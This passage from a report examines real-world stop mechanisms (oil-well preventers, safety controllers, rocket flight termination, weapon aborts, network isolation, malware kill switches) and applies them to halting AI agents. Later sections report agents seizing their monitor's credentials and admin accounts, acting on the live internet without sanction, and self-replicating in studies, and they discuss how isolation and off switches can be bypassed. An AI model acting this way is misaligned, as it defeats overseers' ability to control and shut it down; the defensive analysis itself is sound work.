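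BP disputed this account, saying it rested on "flawed assumptions" that the dead-man system had worked despite its poor maintenance, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*. The shear ram may also have first closed two days later, when underwater robots triggered it. The board calls its sequence the most likely one but does not rule out every alternative. However, the wiring faults and the bent pipe are physical evidence from the recovered equipment.

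Better testing could have revealed some of these weaknesses, but others were limits on what the equipment could do even in perfect condition:

| Weakness | Kind | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pod's wiring drained its battery | Hidden fault | Testing each pod separately |
| Yellow pod's coils opposed each other | Hidden fault | Switching on both coils before installing the valve |
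| No way to check the batteries on the seafloor | Hidden fault | A battery monitor |
| Ram could not cut off-center pipe | Physical limit | A different ram, or procedures that keep the pipe from bending |
| Ram could not reliably cut the thicker pipe used for most of the drilling | Physical limit | Thinner pipe or a stronger ram |
| Strong flow wore away the annular preventer's rubber | Physical limit | Closing it earlier |

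The thicker pipe was no longer in the preventer on April 20, but the plan for cutting it shows how a workaround can weaken an automatic stop. At least one senior supervisor knew that the shear ram was not rated for that pipe. The crew planned to cut it with a stronger ram that could not seal the well, and then close the shear ram. Operators could do this by hand or through the emergency disconnect, but nobody had programmed the dead-man system to take both steps. For most of the drilling, the crew could not rely on the last automatic stop to cut the pipe, even if its wiring and batteries worked.

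Before the accident, neither US rules nor the industry's recommended practices called for tests of the dead-man system. A full test on the rig might not have found the faults, because each pod contained two computers and any one of the four was supposed to be able to complete the sequence. If each computer independently had a one-in-ten chance of being broken, the whole system would pass 9,999 tests out of 10,000, even though at least one computer would be broken about a third of the time. Passing a test therefore shows that the system works at that moment, but not how many of its computers do. In 2014, the board warned that a preventer with Deepwater Horizon's faults could still pass the tests introduced by regulators and the industry since the accident.

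The manufacturer's factory test was better because it checked all four computers separately. It also cut the power and the hydraulic pressure in both orders, to make sure that neither loss alone would start the sequence. The board says the faulty wiring could not have passed this test. An AI developer with several ways to stop an agent should likewise disable all but one during each test. If the developer revokes the agent's credentials and ends its process at the same time, the agent stops, but the developer can't tell whether both methods worked.

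### Triton and the safety controllers

The shutdown failures at Salem and on Deepwater Horizon were accidental, but in 2017 attackers deliberately targeted the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, which investigators named Triton, could reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A check between the controllers' redundant processors had failed, so the controllers went to their safe state, and the plant lost production to an unneeded stop.

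Safety controllers are open to this kind of attack because engineers need to reprogram them from a workstation when the plant changes. An attacker who takes over that workstation may be able to reprogram them too. An altered controller might shut the plant down unnecessarily, or it might look normal and do nothing when the pressure rises. Redundant processors offer little protection if they all receive the same bad program, since their outputs will match.

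The plant's Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, had a key switch on the front panel to defend against this. According to Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems*, the controller accepts new programs when the key is in the "program" position and refuses them in other positions, such as "run". A remote attacker cannot turn the key, but Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that it was in the program position during the attack and that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to recommended practice.

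Schneider Electric afterward advised plants to leave the key in the program position only while changing the program, to lock it away at other times, and to isolate the safety network from the rest of the plant. These measures are simple but inconvenient. Someone has to walk to the controller for every change, so an engineer with several changes to make has a reason to leave the key in the program position. A plant could counter this with an alarm that sounds when the key stays there too long.

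A key switch protects only the program. It does not prevent a sensor from sending false readings or an attacker from persuading an employee to turn the key. If the controller's software reads the key's position and decides whether to accept a change, a flaw in that software could let an attacker bypass the switch. A switch that physically disconnects the circuit for writing new programs would be harder to defeat.

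It is less clear how easily attackers could repeat the attack. Each plant's safety system is different, so causing a particular accident requires detailed knowledge of that plant. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* nonetheless warns that similar attacks could succeed against any process safety system. AI agents that can quickly study a plant's documents and programs would make this detailed knowledge easier to get.

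The systems that monitor AI agents have the same weakness, since they are also software that someone must be able to update. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the tool monitoring them. A developer could require a person to unlock the monitor with a physical key before anyone changes its rules, and could keep those rules on machines that the agents' network cannot reach. These measures would slow legitimate updates, including urgent ones that help the monitor detect a new kind of attack.

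## Destroying rockets and drones in flight, and aborting weapons

Operators can't shut down a rocket in flight and leave it in place, as they can with a chemical plant, because it will fall. If a rocket veers off course and threatens a populated area, safety staff use a flight termination system to destroy it while the wreckage will still fall on empty sea or land.

### How a flight termination system works

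The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), often called RCC 319, contains the common requirements of the US test ranges. A termination usually takes four steps:

1. Radar, satellite navigation or motion sensors track the rocket. The tracking should not rely on the rocket's own guidance, because faulty guidance may be what sent it off course.
2. A computer works out where the wreckage would land if the rocket broke up now, and compares that point with limits that analysts drew before launch.
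3. If the point reaches a limit, a safety officer sends a coded radio command to receivers on the rocket, or a computer on board gives the command.
4. Explosive charges break the rocket open, or valves cut off its fuel.

The limits have to allow for the distance the wreckage travels as it falls. Suppose a rocket is destroyed 30 kilometers up while moving sideways at 600 meters per second. Ignoring air resistance, its wreckage would fall for about 78 seconds and land 47 kilometers away. Each second of delay would move the landing point another 600 meters.

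Closing the valves stops a liquid-fueled engine, but the rocket then hits the ground in one piece with its remaining fuel. Launch ranges accept this only where the risk is low enough, and otherwise require a way to open the tanks and disperse the fuel. A solid-fuel motor has no valve to close, so explosive charges split its casing and release the pressure that produces the thrust. RCC 319 requires that flight termination be irrevocable, that it not detonate the fuel, and that it stop any stage that breaks away early. For a winged drone, forcing the control surfaces into a position that prevents gliding may be better than using explosives.

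A rocket's flight termination system has to work while the rest of the rocket is failing, so it has its own batteries, and a single fault must not be able to disable it. Designers mount duplicate parts as far apart as they can, for example on opposite sides of the rocket and facing different ways, so that one fire or shock is less likely to disable both.

### One failure in a thousand

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for commercial launches, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses. Under the FAA's newer rules, the requirement depends on the danger. The Federal Register (2025) explains that operators estimate the average number of casualties each foreseeable failure would cause outside the areas they control. If the average is above 0.01, or one casualty per hundred such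 failures, the rocket needs a "highly reliable" system, for which the figure is still 0.999. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough.

Demonstrating 0.999 directly would mean destroying about 3,000 rockets without a failure. RCC 319 instead treats the requirement as met if the system follows its design rules and passes a series of tests:

| Test | What engineers do | What it can reveal |
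|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Expose sample parts to harsher heat, cold, shock and vibration than they expect in flight | A weak design |
| Acceptance | Put the parts intended for flight through milder tests | Manufacturing defects |
| Lot test | Fire some of the explosive devices from each batch | A bad batch |
| Service-life test | Retest aging batteries and explosives | Deterioration |
| Pre-launch test | Operate the assembled system with simulators in place of the explosives | Faults in wiring or assembly |

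Engineers therefore calculate the predicted 0.999 from the reliability of the parts, and the prediction is only as good as their allowance for common-cause failures. Two channels that each fail 3% of the time would meet the requirement if their failures were independent, but not if 5% of each channel's failures also disabled the other.

### Taking the safety officer out of the loop

For decades, an officer on the ground watched the tracking display and sent the command to destroy a rocket. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and an Air Force officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because they had stopped receiving its data. The company later found that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly.

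An autonomous flight safety system on board the rocket tracks its flight, checks it against set limits and decides whether to destroy it. SpaceX first relied on one in place of ground commands in February 2017. The system does not need a radio link, and it reacts faster than a person. If an officer takes five seconds to decide, a rocket moving at 600 meters per second travels three kilometers in that time.

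People still decide what should end a flight, but they do so before launch, when they write the rules and test them against simulated flights. The rules also have to cover missing data, because without current position data the computer can't determine whether the rocket is about to cross a limit. Engineers can calculate the shortest time in which the rocket could endanger a protected area from its last known position, and program the computer to end the flight when that time runs out.

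Preset limits on an AI agent's spending or deletions work in a similar way, but a rocket's limits are geographic boundaries, and an agent, unlike a rocket, might try to get around its limits.

### Starship's late breakup

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX's Starship went off course during its first full test flight. In the letter closing its investigation, the FAA (2023) reported that the autonomous system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay".

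Press accounts differ on what was late. According to Insurance Journal (2023), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the destruct command came about 40 seconds late. Fortune (2023) reports him as saying the system took nearly a minute to blow up the rocket. The FAA's account is better evidence because the agency had reviewed the full mishap report. It places the delay after the command, which means detection and decision had worked but the rocket stayed intact during the delay.

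In 40 seconds, the rocket in the earlier example would travel another 24 kilometers. Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico, so the delay hurt nobody. The mishap report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system. SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the system before flying again. On the next flight, in November 2023, the system destroyed the upper stage after its engines shut down early.

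A test that ended with the destruct command would have missed the problem. A drill that confirms that an AI agent's credentials have been revoked but does not measure when its actions stop would miss a similar one.

### Three runaway aircraft

When an aircraft has no working termination system, people have to improvise. Three American cases show how far down the ladder they can get:

| Aircraft | Rungs that failed | What ended the flight |
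|---|---|---|
| Hellcat target drone, California, 1956 | Radio commands; automatic rocket fire from two jets; manual rocket fire | It ran out of fuel |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone, Afghanistan, 2009 | Automatic routines for a lost link; repeated attempts to reconnect | A missile destroyed the engine, and a controller who had regained the link steered the drone into a mountain |
| JLENS radar airship, Maryland and Pennsylvania, 2015 | The tether; automatic deflation | Its trailing lines snagged in the woods |

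The Hellcat was an old fighter that the US Navy had converted into a target for missile tests. After takeoff on August 16, 1956, it did not respond to radio commands and turned toward Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' "Battle of Palmdale" reports that the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver may have failed.

Two Air Force jets caught up with the drone, but a design fault kept their automatic system from firing while they were turning. The Air Force had removed the jets' gun sights a month earlier because the automatic system seemed to make them unnecessary, according to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*. The crews then fired manually and missed with all 208 rockets.

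The rockets did far more damage than the drone. The US Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday* reports that they were supposed to disarm themselves after a miss, but some exploded in the town of Palmdale and others started fires that burned about 600 acres. Nobody was hurt. The drone cut some power lines and crashed in the desert. In hindsight, the Air Force would have done better not to fire, but it could not know that the drone would miss Los Angeles. Any attack on a data center could also harm bystanders.

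The Reaper had more rungs, but most of them relied on its software or its radio link. Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) explains that such drones would circle in a preset pattern if they lost contact, and head home if the link stayed down too long. Operators could wipe a drone's data only over that same link, and they could not destroy the drone remotely.

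On September 13, 2009, an armed Reaper drone that had lost its control link flew toward the border with Tajikistan, and the Air Force had to act before it crossed. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said that the order to fire came only after all options for regaining control had failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relies on press coverage of leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the controller regained the link at the last minute. The US Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, does not mention this. If the leaked account is right, it was worth trying to reconnect even after the fighter took off, because regaining the link let someone choose where the drone would crash.

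JLENS was a pair of unmanned airships that the Army moored in Maryland to watch for cruise missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (2016), on October 28, 2015, a pressure sensor failed on one of them, so the fans that should have kept it pressurized did not run. The airship turned sideways to the wind and broke its tether.

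An automatic device should then have deflated the airship and brought it down within two miles. But the device lost power when the tether broke, because the airship got its electricity through the tether and nobody had installed the device's backup batteries.

The US Army's accident report (2017) describes emergency blowers with three battery units of their own, which were still running in the final pictures of the airship. Blowers like these keep an airship inflated, so the airship had backup power for staying up but none for its deflation device. Designers could have made the device trigger when it lost power, but then any power failure would have brought down a 7,000-pound airship.

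The airship drifted about 150 miles in four hours while fighter jets followed it. Its trailing tether damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people. After it came to rest, state police fired about 100 shotgun shells into its nose to finish deflating it, the news site Technical.ly reports.

### Five ways to call off a weapon

A weapon may need a stop even when nothing is broken, because an ambulance has driven up to the target or the war has ended. The main methods differ in what they leave behind:

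| Stop | How it works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A command brings an aircraft or drone back before it attacks | A usable weapon |
| Wave-off | An operator breaks off an attack that has already begun | A weapon that can attack again or must come down elsewhere |
| Command destruct | A signal destroys the weapon in flight | Debris |
| Self-destruct | The weapon destroys itself after a set time or event | Debris |
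| Self-deactivation | The weapon uses up something it needs, such as battery power | Explosives that someone still has to clear |

Recall, wave-off and command destruct need a working link to the weapon. Some small attack drones, such as the American Switchblade, let the operator call off a dive in its last seconds. Self-destruct and self-deactivation work without a link, but nobody can use them to respond to new information.

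Many weapons cannot be aborted after launch. Artillery shells and unguided rockets usually have no receiver for an abort command. An antitank missile that flies for ten seconds leaves its crew little time to decide to abort, and if the missile guides itself, the crew can take cover as soon as they fire.

Long-range nuclear missiles fly for about half an hour, long enough to abort them. The US military fits termination systems to its test missiles, and in November 2023 it destroyed a Minuteman III over the Pacific after a fault during a test. Missiles on alert have no such system. The usual reason is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the whole force in flight. The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in 1990 that the US should install one anyway, to protect against accidental or unauthorized launches.

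### The mine rule

Land mines can remain dangerous for decades after a war ends. A protocol to the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* requires some mines to have a two-rung escalation ladder. The protocol, amended in 1996, has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*.

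The rule covers antipersonnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most one in 100 of those.

The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a component the mine needs to work, such as a battery. Self-deactivation is a well-chosen second rung because a battery that dies early may prevent the mine from destroying itself, but it also prevents the mine from working.

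Testing the self-destruct mechanism and its backup together against the one-in-1,000 limit would take about 3,000 mines without a failure. Testing them separately takes only 29 mines for the self-destruct mechanism and 299 for the backup. Separate testing gives somewhat less confidence overall, and it is valid only if the two mechanisms fail for unrelated reasons.

Some mines have an anti-handling device that sets them off when anyone tampers with them. The protocol bans such a device on a self-deactivating mine if the device can still work after the mine has deactivated, because it could kill the person clearing the mine.

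The numbers do not apply to every mine. An army may place antipersonnel mines without either mechanism if it fences, marks and guards the area and clears the mines before leaving. It is exempt from these duties if an enemy attack drives it out. Scattered antivehicle mines need the two mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

### Claimed and observed failure rates

Cluster munitions release many small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can lie on the ground like mines. The Israeli M85 bomblet has a self-destruct device to prevent this. Its manufacturer claims that less than 1% fail, according to Ynetnews, and Human Rights Watch (2006) reports a failure rate of 1.3% to 2.3% in testing. But *M85* (2007), a joint study by Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defense research establishment and a consultancy, puts the failure rate in combat at around 10%.

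Reported failure rates for other bomblets show a similar gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) reports that some manufacturers claim rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists have frequently reported 10% to 30%. The specialists may see the worst sites, which would make their figures too high. But conditions are also easier in tests than in war, where bomblets may be old and land on rough ground.

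Some of the gap comes from what people count. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid, 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail to explode in a test, and 35 of those are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the "dangerous dud rate", which includes only the armed bomblets, is 0.7%, even though the other 315 still contain explosives.

The M85's self-destruct device starts only when the bomblet arms during its fall, so anything that prevents arming disables both the device and the main fuze.

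When an army uses millions of bomblets, even a low failure rate leaves many behind. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that if only 1% of the bomblets used over southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed, about 40,000 would have remained.

The M85 failed in combat about ten times as often as its manufacturer claimed. If the backup in scattered mines also failed ten times as often as the mine rule assumes, one mine in 100 would still work after 120 days instead of one in 1,000. The protocol has no inspectors to detect this. Similar caution applies to AI developers' figures for their own monitors and stops, especially when the developer also designed the test.

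### What US policy and the UN talks require

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version requires testing to show that such a weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off, and the military must be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that shows unintended behavior.

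The directive does not require a radio link for aborting a weapon in flight. A weapon without a receiver could comply by stopping at preset limits, much as an autonomous flight safety system does. The weapon only has to end its attack and does not have to destroy itself.

No treaty yet sets comparable rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, says that more than 100 states had pushed for a new law, but all 128 parties had to agree and Russia objected. The conference instead agreed to work "by consensus" on an instrument that may not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*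 (2026) attributes the outcome to both US and Russian opposition. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding requirement to build an abort or deactivation mechanism into these weapons. But in 2023, government experts at the talks agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their operation.

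A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This duty has little effect once they have launched a weapon that nobody can call back.

### When the enemy attacks the abort link

The main military objection to an abort link is that an enemy can attack it. The enemy can jam the link so that abort commands do not arrive, or hijack it and send false ones. The radio signals may also reveal where the operators are.

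Designers have to decide whether a weapon carries on or aborts when its radio link is jammed. Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons and then wants to abort ten, but the enemy jams half of the weapons at random. If jammed weapons carry on, about five unwanted attacks go ahead. If jammed weapons abort, those five attacks are stopped, but so are about 495 that the army wanted. An army that expects jamming has a strong reason to let its weapons carry on, because otherwise the enemy could defend itself with a cheap transmitter.

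Test ranges can make the opposite choice, since an unneeded stop loses them only a drone. RCC 319 requires some test drones to come down within an evacuated area if they lose their control signal. To reduce unneeded crashes, designers may have the drone come down only when it has lost both its control link and its separate termination link.

Encryption is a good defense against hijacking. A receiver can reject any command that lacks a secret code, and giving each weapon a different code limits the damage if one leaks. If the receiver accepts only an abort command, an enemy with the code could abort the weapon but not redirect it. These measures don't prevent an enemy from jamming the abort signal.

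A link that does not use radio is much harder to jam. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them as they fly. The cable limits their range, and it can snag or break.

Preset limits avoid the link, but they can't account for an ambulance that arrives after launch. A weapon may also need satellite navigation to know when it has reached a boundary, and an enemy can also jam or falsify that signal. A timer inside the weapon is harder to interfere with.

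The objection is weaker for weapons that already have a link for other purposes. Operators can retarget newer Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, so an enemy already has a reason to attack that link, and using it for aborts adds little risk.

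## Cutting a system off from the network

Cutting an AI agent off from the network can be enough to stop it, because most of its actions on the outside world travel over a network. For example, an agent that cannot reach the bank cannot move money, whatever credentials it holds. With a weapon, however, a jammed radio link can remove the last chance to abort.

### From one address to a whole network

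Machines on the internet use numerical addresses to send each other traffic. Responders can block one address or cut off everything in a building. The times below are rough estimates for organizations that have prepared.

| What responders cut | Who can act | How fast | What else they cut off | Typical missed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One address | The service under attack, or a network that carries the traffic | Seconds to minutes | Anyone sharing the address | The agent switches to another address |
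| One machine | Whoever runs the local network | Minutes | Other programs on the machine | Wi-Fi, a second cable or a USB drive |
| A data center's links | The data center operator | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building | A private line to another site, or a cellular modem |
| The carriers' connections to the data center | Transit carriers, internet exchanges, the building's landlord | Hours to days | Every customer in the building, perhaps neighbors too | One carrier that nobody reached |
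| The routes to a block of addresses | The network that announces them | Minutes | At least 256 addresses | Addresses outside the block |

Blocking an IP address is quick, but many services may share it. In August 2022, Austrian internet providers followed a court order against pirate sites and blocked 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for others. The providers' customers could no longer reach thousands of unrelated websites.

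Staff can isolate a machine by unplugging its network cable or by closing its port on the network switch, the device that connects the machines in a building. Security software on the machine can also isolate it, but an agent with administrator rights could turn that software off, so closing the port is safer.

Data centers usually buy connections from several carriers and bring the cables in at different points, so that one digging accident cannot take them offline. This redundancy also makes them harder to isolate. If a building has six links and staff close each one correctly 98% of the time, they leave at least one open about 11% of the time. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions that any shutdown order raises. To verify that a data center is cut off, staff would have to check that nothing inside responds to connections from outside and that nothing inside can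 send data out.

If the operator will not act, the carriers that connect the system to the internet can cut it off. In November 2008, two carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled much of the world's spam, after a *Washington Post* reporter showed them evidence. Spam fell by more than half. A few days later, McColo got back online for several hours through a third carrier, and criminals apparently used the time to move control of one group of infected machines to Russia. The first two carriers acted voluntarily, and a government that had to compel each carrier would probably move much more slowly.

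Another way to cut off a machine is to withdraw the routes to it. Networks constantly announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. When a network withdraws an announcement, the others can no longer send traffic to those addresses. The machine may still be able to send traffic out, though, and a one-way message could be enough to instruct a copy elsewhere. Route changes can also spread further than intended. In February 2008, Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked abroad, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours.

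### What isolation leaves running

An isolated system keeps running. Suppose an agent manages a refrigerated warehouse from a server in the building. After staff cut the internet link, the agent can no longer place orders, but it can still drive the forklifts, lock the doors and change the temperature, because that equipment is on the building's own network. Responders have to cut that network too, but someone has to take manual control of the refrigeration first.

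Leaving a disconnected machine on preserves its memory, which may hold the agent's recent text and any encryption keys it was using. Investigators would lose these if the machine were turned off. But while the machine is on, the agent can do harm, such as deleting records or damaging files it can still reach.

### The operators' own way in

Many servers contain a small second computer with its own network connection, which lets staff restart the server or replace its software remotely, even after the main system has crashed. An agent that reached this management network could do the same to its own server and to others. The risk is realistic, since OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator accounts in July 2026. Isolating a system therefore requires cutting its management connection too.

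Once the system's network connection is closed, staff can no longer send a shutdown command or check remotely whether the system has stopped. Someone therefore has to be in the building with a keyboard, a key to the room and written instructions.

Losing network access can greatly slow a recovery, as it did in Facebook's outage of about six hours on October 4, 2021. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centers from one another, and its systems then withdrew the routes that other networks needed to find its services. The company wrote the next day that its backup management network had also gone down, so it had to send engineers to the sites. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to alter even in person. Engineers also had to restore services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and power use could have caused new failures.

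Reconnecting a system after a deliberate isolation would take longer, because staff would first have to make sure the agent was gone. If inspecting a server by hand takes ten minutes, ten technicians would need about 33 hours to inspect 2,000 servers. A data center could save some of that time by keeping a separate management line that stays unplugged until someone connects it for a particular repair.

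### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

All of these cuts assume that responders know where the system is. Self-spreading malware shows what happens when copies are already in many places.

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It began spreading on May 12, 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. It encrypted victims' files, including many at Britain's National Health Service, and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. Marcus Hutchins stopped it the same day, as he describes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). He ran a sample, saw it contact a web domain that nobody owned, and registered the domain. He had registered several thousand others in the previous year to track infections. This practice was so common that someone was bound to register the WannaCry domain, according to *The WannaCry kill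 switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (Virus Bulletin, 2017).

Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact the domain before attacking and quit if it got an answer. Hutchins did not know this when he registered the domain. An employee who examined the code at first concluded that the registration had triggered the encryption. Hutchins learned otherwise by running the worm with and without access to the domain.

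The stop worked only while the worm could reach one server, because the worm was fail-open and would otherwise run. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) recounts that attackers repeatedly flooded the server with traffic. Some firewall operators and internet providers may also have blocked its domain, which would have put the machines behind them at greater risk. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* warns that losing the connection could set off dormant copies. Disconnecting an infected machine is normally a sensible precaution, but here it could undo the stop.

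WannaCry infections persisted after the emergency ended. Kryptos Logic attributed about 727,000 IP addresses to likely victims in the first two weeks. About 18 months later, more than 630,000 addresses in 194 countries still contacted the domain in a single week, according to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*. These figures are not counts of computers, because many machines can share an address and addresses can be reassigned.

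Hutchins warned at the time that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again, and people did. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, examined 2,725 altered versions circulating in late 2018, and all bypassed the switch. By luck, the part that encrypted files was broken in every one. Someone had edited the finished program, without needing its source code. An off switch built into a copy of an AI model would have the same weakness if whoever held the copy, or the agent itself, could edit the software around it.

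### Conficker's changing list of domains

Each machine infected by the Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried them in search of instructions. The worm's author needed to own only one of them. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could register or block the names first.

A security company called FireEye had tried this against an earlier network of infected machines, Srizbi, but had trouble paying for it, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks. Against Conficker, Microsoft, domain registries and researchers shared the work. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives most of this chronology:

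| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 21, 2008 | Conficker begins to spread, four weeks after Microsoft released a repair |
| February 12, 2009 | The working group announces itself, with every name for the next ten days already registered |
| March 10 and 17, 2009 | The group misses two domains, and more machines download a new version |
| April 1, 2009 | The new version starts generating 50,000 names a day, in more than 100 national and general domains |
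| Late 2009 | Between 5 and 13 million machines still have the early versions |

The group now needed help from registries around the world, some of which would not block a name without a court order. Piscitello (2010) points out in *Conficker Summary and Review* that when the list of names changes daily, even a one-day wait for a court order can defeat the block. China, which the group had expected to be difficult, agreed quickly. By November 2009, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), the group had more than 300 member organizations, and automated checks warned it of any name that remained open.

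Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so one missed domain would reach about 1% of those machines that day. But infected machines could now also pass updates directly to one another, so the author could reach a few and let them update the rest. In April 2009, an update spread this way and installed fake antivirus software.

The group largely kept the worm's author from using the early versions, but it could not clean the infected machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after researchers took over the domains. They suggest that some internet providers thought removing a neutralized worm wasn't worth the trouble, though the same machines tended to catch other malware.

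Blocking domains disarmed the Conficker worm because infected machines relied on those domains for instructions. It would not disarm a copy of an AI agent that carries its own model and instructions, since that copy can act without further commands.

### AI agents that copy themselves

To copy itself fully, an agent must get into another machine with suitable chips, transfer the model weights and harness, and start them running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence for Palisade Research, an AI safety group, by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The Opus agents installed an openly available model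 because they had no access to their own weights. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of its runs. In another test, it spread from Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 62% of them. Infected machines without strong enough chips sent their AI queries to infected machines with stronger ones. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine controlled the spread, but responders to a similar outbreak might do well to isolate the machines with AI chips first, since the others depend on them for reasoning.

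Both teams planted the weaknesses their agents exploited. Palisade's targets also had no intrusion detection, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on self-copying conflicting, but both studies it considers date from 2025.

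Neither test measured whether an agent would copy itself without being asked. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts. But agents have left their test environments for other reasons. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's account of a July 2026 cyber test, in which it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet.

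Each copy in Palisade's main experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy tries to make another every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, one copy becomes about 13,000 in twelve hours. If a third of attempts succeed, it becomes about 100. Palisade's simulator also produced 13,000. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports this figure as an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of weak targets.

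Suppose responders can find and isolate 50 machines an hour. They have to start within about five hours in the faster case, or about twelve in the slower one, before new copies appear faster than they can remove them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

### Slowing the spread

An outbreak dies out if, on average, each copy makes fewer than one further copy before someone shuts it down. Measures against spread can therefore help even if they don't prevent all copying.

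Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest strong identity checks at the services a rogue agent would want to use. These checks could apply to anyone renting a cloud machine, opening an account with a payment service or earning money on an online work platform. Barnett and colleagues also propose finding and fixing security flaws in advance, and running publicity campaigns that ask people not to cooperate with rogue AI.

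Identity checks would not have slowed the agents in either 2026 test, because those agents used machines they had broken into. An agent could also operate through a customer who has already passed the checks, or pay someone to pass them. The checks should work better against an agent that needs to rent many powerful chips for a long time.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes extending the idea from people to agents. Every legitimate copy of an agent would have its own registration, linked to the agent that created it, and banks, airlines and other firms would refuse to deal with unregistered copies. Registered agents might also have to report any unregistered copies they encountered. This could keep an unregistered copy from doing business, but it would not stop the copy from running on a stolen machine.

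Another option is to limit how fast data can leave a machine. The weights of the larger open model in Palisade's tests take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, but 26 hours at a hundredth of that speed. The limit protects a secret model better than a public one, because a public model's weights can be downloaded from elsewhere. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the weights to the new machine from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it.

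### Finding the copies

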